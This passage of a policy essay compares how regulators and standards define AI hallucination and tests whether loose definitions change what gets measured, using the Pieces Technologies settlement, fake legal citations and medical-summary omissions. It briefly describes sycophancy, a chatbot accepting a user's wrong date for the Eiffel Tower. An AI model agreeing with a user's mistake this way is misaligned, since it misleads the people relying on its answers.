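|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, opening list | Confabulation | Erroneous or false content, confidently stated | Mainly the facts | Voluntary | General actions, with no set test or passing score |
| NIST, section on confabulation | Confabulation | As above, plus divergence from the input or contradiction of earlier output | The facts, the input and earlier output | Voluntary | As above |
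| European Commission, safety chapter | "Hallucinate" | None | Not stated | Voluntary code for meeting legal obligations | Evaluation if the provider identifies a related systemic risk |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy | No fixed measure | Depends on the system's task | Law, for high-risk systems | The provider declares its accuracy and measures |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Accuracy | Personal data that are accurate and, where necessary, up to date | The facts about a person, considering the purpose of the data | Law | None |
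| TC260, 2024 framework | Hallucination | Untruthful or unreasonable content presented as fact | The facts and what is reasonable | Guidance | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Inaccurate content | Gross inconsistency with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception | Common knowledge and opinion | National standard that supports registration | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, plus a review of documents |
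| GB/T 45654-2025 | Unreliable content | No gross errors, but no help to the user | The user's needs | As above | As above |

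## Does a loose definition change what is tested and required?

NIST's guidance and the EU's code largely leave organisations to decide what counts as a hallucination and how to test for it. An argument that this freedom has consequences needs four premises:

1. The official texts leave the failure undefined or describe it broadly.
2. Organisations that have to comply therefore choose the test themselves.
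3. The tests they can choose from detect different failures.
4. Failures outside the chosen test go unmeasured, so nobody remedies them.

If all four claims are true, a loose definition changes which failures organisations look for and correct. The first claim describes the American and European texts well. It fits China's 2025 standard less well because that standard sets a passing score, although the score mixes false answers with many other risks. The other three claims are about what companies, hospitals and courts do, so reading the texts can't settle them.

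### A company that chose its own measure

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' charts and drafts notes for hospital doctors. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000, which is the same limit, for "severe" ones.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state found the advertised accuracy "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the claims may have broken its law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the agreement concerned only that rate.

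The agreement runs for five years and, according to the company, was not a financial settlement. Another law firm, Troutman (2024), explains that if Pieces advertises a measure of this kind, it must either disclose what the measure means and how it calculates the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.

Without those disclosures, a hospital could do little with the advertised rates. The settlement describes hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which might include a note that misleads a doctor by leaving out an allergy. But the advertised rates covered only "critical" and "severe" hallucinations, so they also depended on how Pieces defined those words. The denominator matters just as much, because a rate per sentence is lower than the rate per note. If the rate were one in 100,000 sentences and a typical note had 20 sentences, about one note in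 5,000 would contain a severe hallucination.

A rate this low is also hard to verify. Suppose that reviewers check $n$ randomly chosen notes and find no severe hallucination. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one note in 100,000, they need

$$(1-0.00001)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx 300{,}000$$

A hospital that checked 1,000 notes and found no errors could rule out only error rates above about 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

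Pieces chose its own measure, which fits the second premise. But the claim was advertising, and the state challenged it under a general law on deception, so the case doesn't show that a loosely worded AI rule led the company to choose an easy test. The settlement also left the choice of definition to Pieces. If the company published a definition that ignored omissions, it would still satisfy a duty to disclose the definition.

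Sellers of legal software have made similar claims. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, describes a 2025 California case, Flowz Digital v. Dalal. The court had questioned a filing that cited one invented case and misrepresented two others. The lawyers replied that they had used Lexis+ AI, which its maker had marketed as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". A buyer could take that phrase to mean only that the cited cases exist, or also that they support what the software says about them.

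Charlotin later compared several vendors' past and present marketing and thought most had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% when they tested leading legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

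### What a hallucination-only rule would miss

The third premise has the best evidence, much of it from medicine. Asgari and colleagues studied clinical summaries with a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. These summaries would pass a rule that limited hallucinations to 2% and did not require anyone to check for omissions, even though omissions were more common.

The hallucination rate and the omission rate should not simply be added together, because hallucinations are naturally measured as a share of the statements in the summary, and omissions as a share of the important points in the source. The rates alone also don't show which failure did more harm, since a summary can safely leave out a great deal.

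Doctors who use such software have also mentioned missing or confusing details more often than hallucinations when reporting inaccurate information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of mostly positive written comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. The comments were not a systematic check, and a doctor who relies on a summary may not notice what it leaves out, so omissions could have been more common than the comments suggest.

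In one summary, the software changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", which the study calls a hallucination. But *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* recorded inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately in summaries of 100 emergency visits written by the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A hospital using those three categories would probably call the change an inaccuracy, so its hallucination rate would exclude an error that could lead to the wrong treatment.

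Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of such summaries. The studies used different software and documents as well as different definitions, so the range doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the definitions.

A test for hallucinations could also miss loops, outdated answers and sycophancy, researchers' term for a model's habit of agreeing with a user's mistake. For example, a user might ask, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, so how old was it in 1999?" A chatbot that replies "100 years" does the arithmetic correctly but accepts the wrong date. The tower opened in 1889, so it was 110 years old.

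The table shows what three common kinds of test would be likely to detect.

| Failure | Short factual questions | Checking the summary against its source | Checking the source for points left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong birthday, flatly stated | Detected | No source to check | No source to check |
| Penicillin allergy left out of a summary | Not tested | Missed | Detected |
| One accurate sentence repeated to the length limit | Probably missed | Missed | Detected if other points are missing |
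| Former football manager described as the current one | Detected if the answer key is current | Missed if the source is equally old | Missed |
| Agreement with the wrong year in a question | Missed unless some questions contain mistakes | No source to check | No source to check |

An old answer key can accept an outdated answer or, worse, mark the current one wrong. Tests that ask about invented animals, like those by Bang and colleagues, cover some sycophancy, since a model that describes the animal has accepted the question's false assumption that it exists. These tests would not show whether the model also accepts a wrong date for a real building.

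Koenecke and colleagues counted loops in transcripts as hallucinations, but other speech researchers count them separately, so whether a hallucination test covers loops depends on the tester's definition. A hospital that bought transcription software because of its low hallucination rate would need to know whether the seller had counted loops.

These gaps support the third premise but not necessarily the fourth, because a remedy aimed at one failure can reduce another that nobody is measuring. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared single language models with a system that divides the work among several AI agents, on decisions about treating strokes. The average hallucination rate was 33.6% for the single models and 20.6% for the multi-agent system. The omission rate was also lower for the multi-agent system, at 24.5% compared with 38.5%,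 so a team that had measured only hallucinations would still have reduced omissions by switching to it.

Reducing one kind of failure can also increase another. A developer could lower a summary's hallucination count by shortening it, since it would contain fewer statements that could be wrong, but the shorter summary might omit more. In experiments by Ivgi and colleagues, random sampling reduced loops but increased false answers. Developers may also work on a failure for reasons unrelated to any rule. Cardoso and colleagues measured loops separately mainly because the loops slowed down other users' requests.

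### Invented cases and misread ones

Some errors in court filings are easier to check than others. In Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited nonexistent decisions. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

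A reader can expose an invented case by searching for it in a legal database. Even this check briefly failed after Mata, because the judge attached one of the fake opinions to the ruling. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, initially imported the fake opinion's text, according to UNC Law Library. They soon replaced the text with an image and added warnings.

Charlotin includes a decision if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives these counts from the database for the United States:

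| Period | Cases | With a fine or other monetary sanction | With a referral for professional discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 37 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

Courts evidently notice false citations, but in most of these cases they imposed neither penalty. They sometimes gave a warning or dismissed the claim instead. More than half of the cases from 2025 and 2026 involved people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose. However, a federal court in Oregon imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on one lawyer, according to heise's *AI hallucinations in court*.

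Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of that year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Even for such a checkable error, the totals differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had recorded 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797. For the brief in Mata, Charlotin's summary mentions at least six nonexistent decisions, but the database's tally lists ten. In a later ruling, an appeals court put the number at seven.

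Charlotin's tally for Mata, which is famous for its fake cases, also lists seven misrepresentations of case law. A misrepresented case can be real but fail to support the lawyer's argument. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case passes an automatic citation check and may look relevant on a quick read.

In the later appeals court ruling, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, for example, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer claimed that an earlier decision, *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, had reversed a sanction. *Lewis* is a real case, but it upheld the sanction. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, and Elrod wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been open about using AI.

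Elrod observed that AI errors in filings are now often false quotations or legal claims attached to real cases. If so, recorded cases could have fallen partly because errors are harder to notice, rather than rarer. The database doesn't show which is true, because it contains only the errors that courts found and wrote about. Courts may also not have dealt with some of the most recent filings yet.

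A lawyer may also correct only the part of an error that is easy to check. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. This lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI.

A loose definition probably did not cause this, although it looks like the fourth premise at work. Checking whether a quotation exists takes a search, while checking whether a decision supports an argument means reading it, and even a perfect definition of hallucination would not make the reading quicker. Misread cases are also measured to some extent. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type in the database,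 but that misrepresented precedents were also frequent.

Hallucinated citations are easy to check, but many still get published. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the errors. In court, an opposing lawyer benefits from finding a false citation and a judge can penalize it, but a scientific reviewer has less reason to look up every reference.

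### Duties that do not use the word

Many duties apply to false AI output without defining hallucination. In Fletcher, the court relied on its power to discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and to punish abuse of the judicial process. It had earlier considered requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked any AI-generated text for accuracy. Several commenters thought this rule was unnecessary because lawyers already had to give courts accurate information, and the court dropped the proposal.

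The lawyer's duty to check the software's output covered both the invented quotations and the misreading of Lewis, a real decision. The law of negligence works similarly. If a doctor prescribed penicillin after relying on a summary that omitted an allergy, a court would ask if the people involved had taken reasonable care, regardless of whether the omission counted as a hallucination.

The word may still affect penalties. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded an attorney who had made citation errors to "exercise care and diligence". A dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had recently imposed for citations hallucinated by AI. Other facts may explain the milder response, so this one case doesn't show that calling an error an AI hallucination leads to a harsher penalty.

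European complaints about ChatGPT also rely on accuracy. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed the first with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, because ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, almost the same error as the wrong birthday in output (d). According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI said it could not correct the date. The company could only block data in response to certain prompts, which noyb argued would leave the false information in the system.

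The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen has never been accused of a crime. But he does have three sons, and the reply gave his home town correctly.

noyb titled its announcement *AI Hallucinations*, but the legal grounds in the complaint do not use the word. noyb (2025) argues there that the output was false, that OpenAI had to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, and that it had therefore broken Article 5 of the GDPR. "Hallucination" appears once, in the account of the facts, for the ages that ChatGPT gave the two boys. The complaint mentions these because the gap between them was close to the real one.

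In the complaint, noyb asks Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen, and suggests a fine. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it had since added online search to the version of ChatGPT the complaint concerned, and that it was still working to "reduce hallucinations". noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after the change, but says the false data may remain in the model.

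Relying on accuracy avoids a dispute over whether the false murder story was a hallucination or a confabulation, but it raises the question of how to define personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen says that whether invented output counts as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. The murder story appeared factual, whereas a user who requested a detective story about a neighbour would probably know it was fiction. By October 2026, Ireland's data protection authority was handling the complaint.

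An accuracy duty can be as loose about testing as a rule on hallucination. A requirement to take "every reasonable step" does not specify how many people's names OpenAI should test, or how often ChatGPT may be wrong about them. But an accuracy duty covers more failures, including outdated information about a person.

### Broad rules with specific tests

Broad wording can cover failures that nobody expected, a benefit that the four-premise argument leaves out. A rule written just after Mata might have banned only citations of nonexistent cases. Such a rule would not have covered false quotations from real cases, or the police testimony that ChatGPT invented for a murder appeal in New Mexico. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined the lawyer responsible.

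A rule can be both broad and fairly precise. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring people who file documents to verify that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". The word "exist" covers invented cases, and "accurately cited" also covers other errors, although it is not obvious whether a lawyer who gives the correct page number but misunderstands the decision has cited it accurately.

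Technical standards can supply the details that a law leaves out. A general duty of accuracy could remain in force for years while standards bodies updated the tests for medical summaries, legal research and speech recognition. Standards for summaries could require developers to report separate rates for unsupported statements and omissions, along with the total used to calculate each rate. The Texas settlement takes part of this approach by requiring Pieces to explain its measures or have an auditor substantiate them.

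A standard helps only if it covers the important failures and people follow it. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only one study analysed risks to patients, and only two tested the software on data from institutions or patients not involved in its development. A reporting checklist can reveal these gaps but has no power to make a hospital run the missing tests.

### Missing evidence of cause

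No study appears to have tested whether changing a definition changes what organisations measure or fix. The medical studies show that tests of hallucination can miss omissions, but they do not show that any company ignored omissions because a rule did not mention them. A company might have ignored them anyway, because checking a long medical record for missing details takes more work than checking the sentences of a short summary. The court cases are inconclusive for a similar reason, since misread decisions are harder to check than invented ones.

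If Pieces changed its measures after it had to disclose their definitions, that would be a little evidence that disclosure affects what a company chooses to measure. But Pieces is only one company, and it was under investigation, so it might have changed them for other reasons, such as avoiding further publicity.

Florida's new rule allows a better test. A researcher could count invented and misread cases separately in Florida's state courts before and after May 2026, and compare them with counts from states that kept their old rules, since better AI models should affect all the states in much the same way. The researcher would also have to check a random sample of filings, because the new rule might make Florida's judges look harder, which could raise the recorded number of errors even if lawyers were making fewer.
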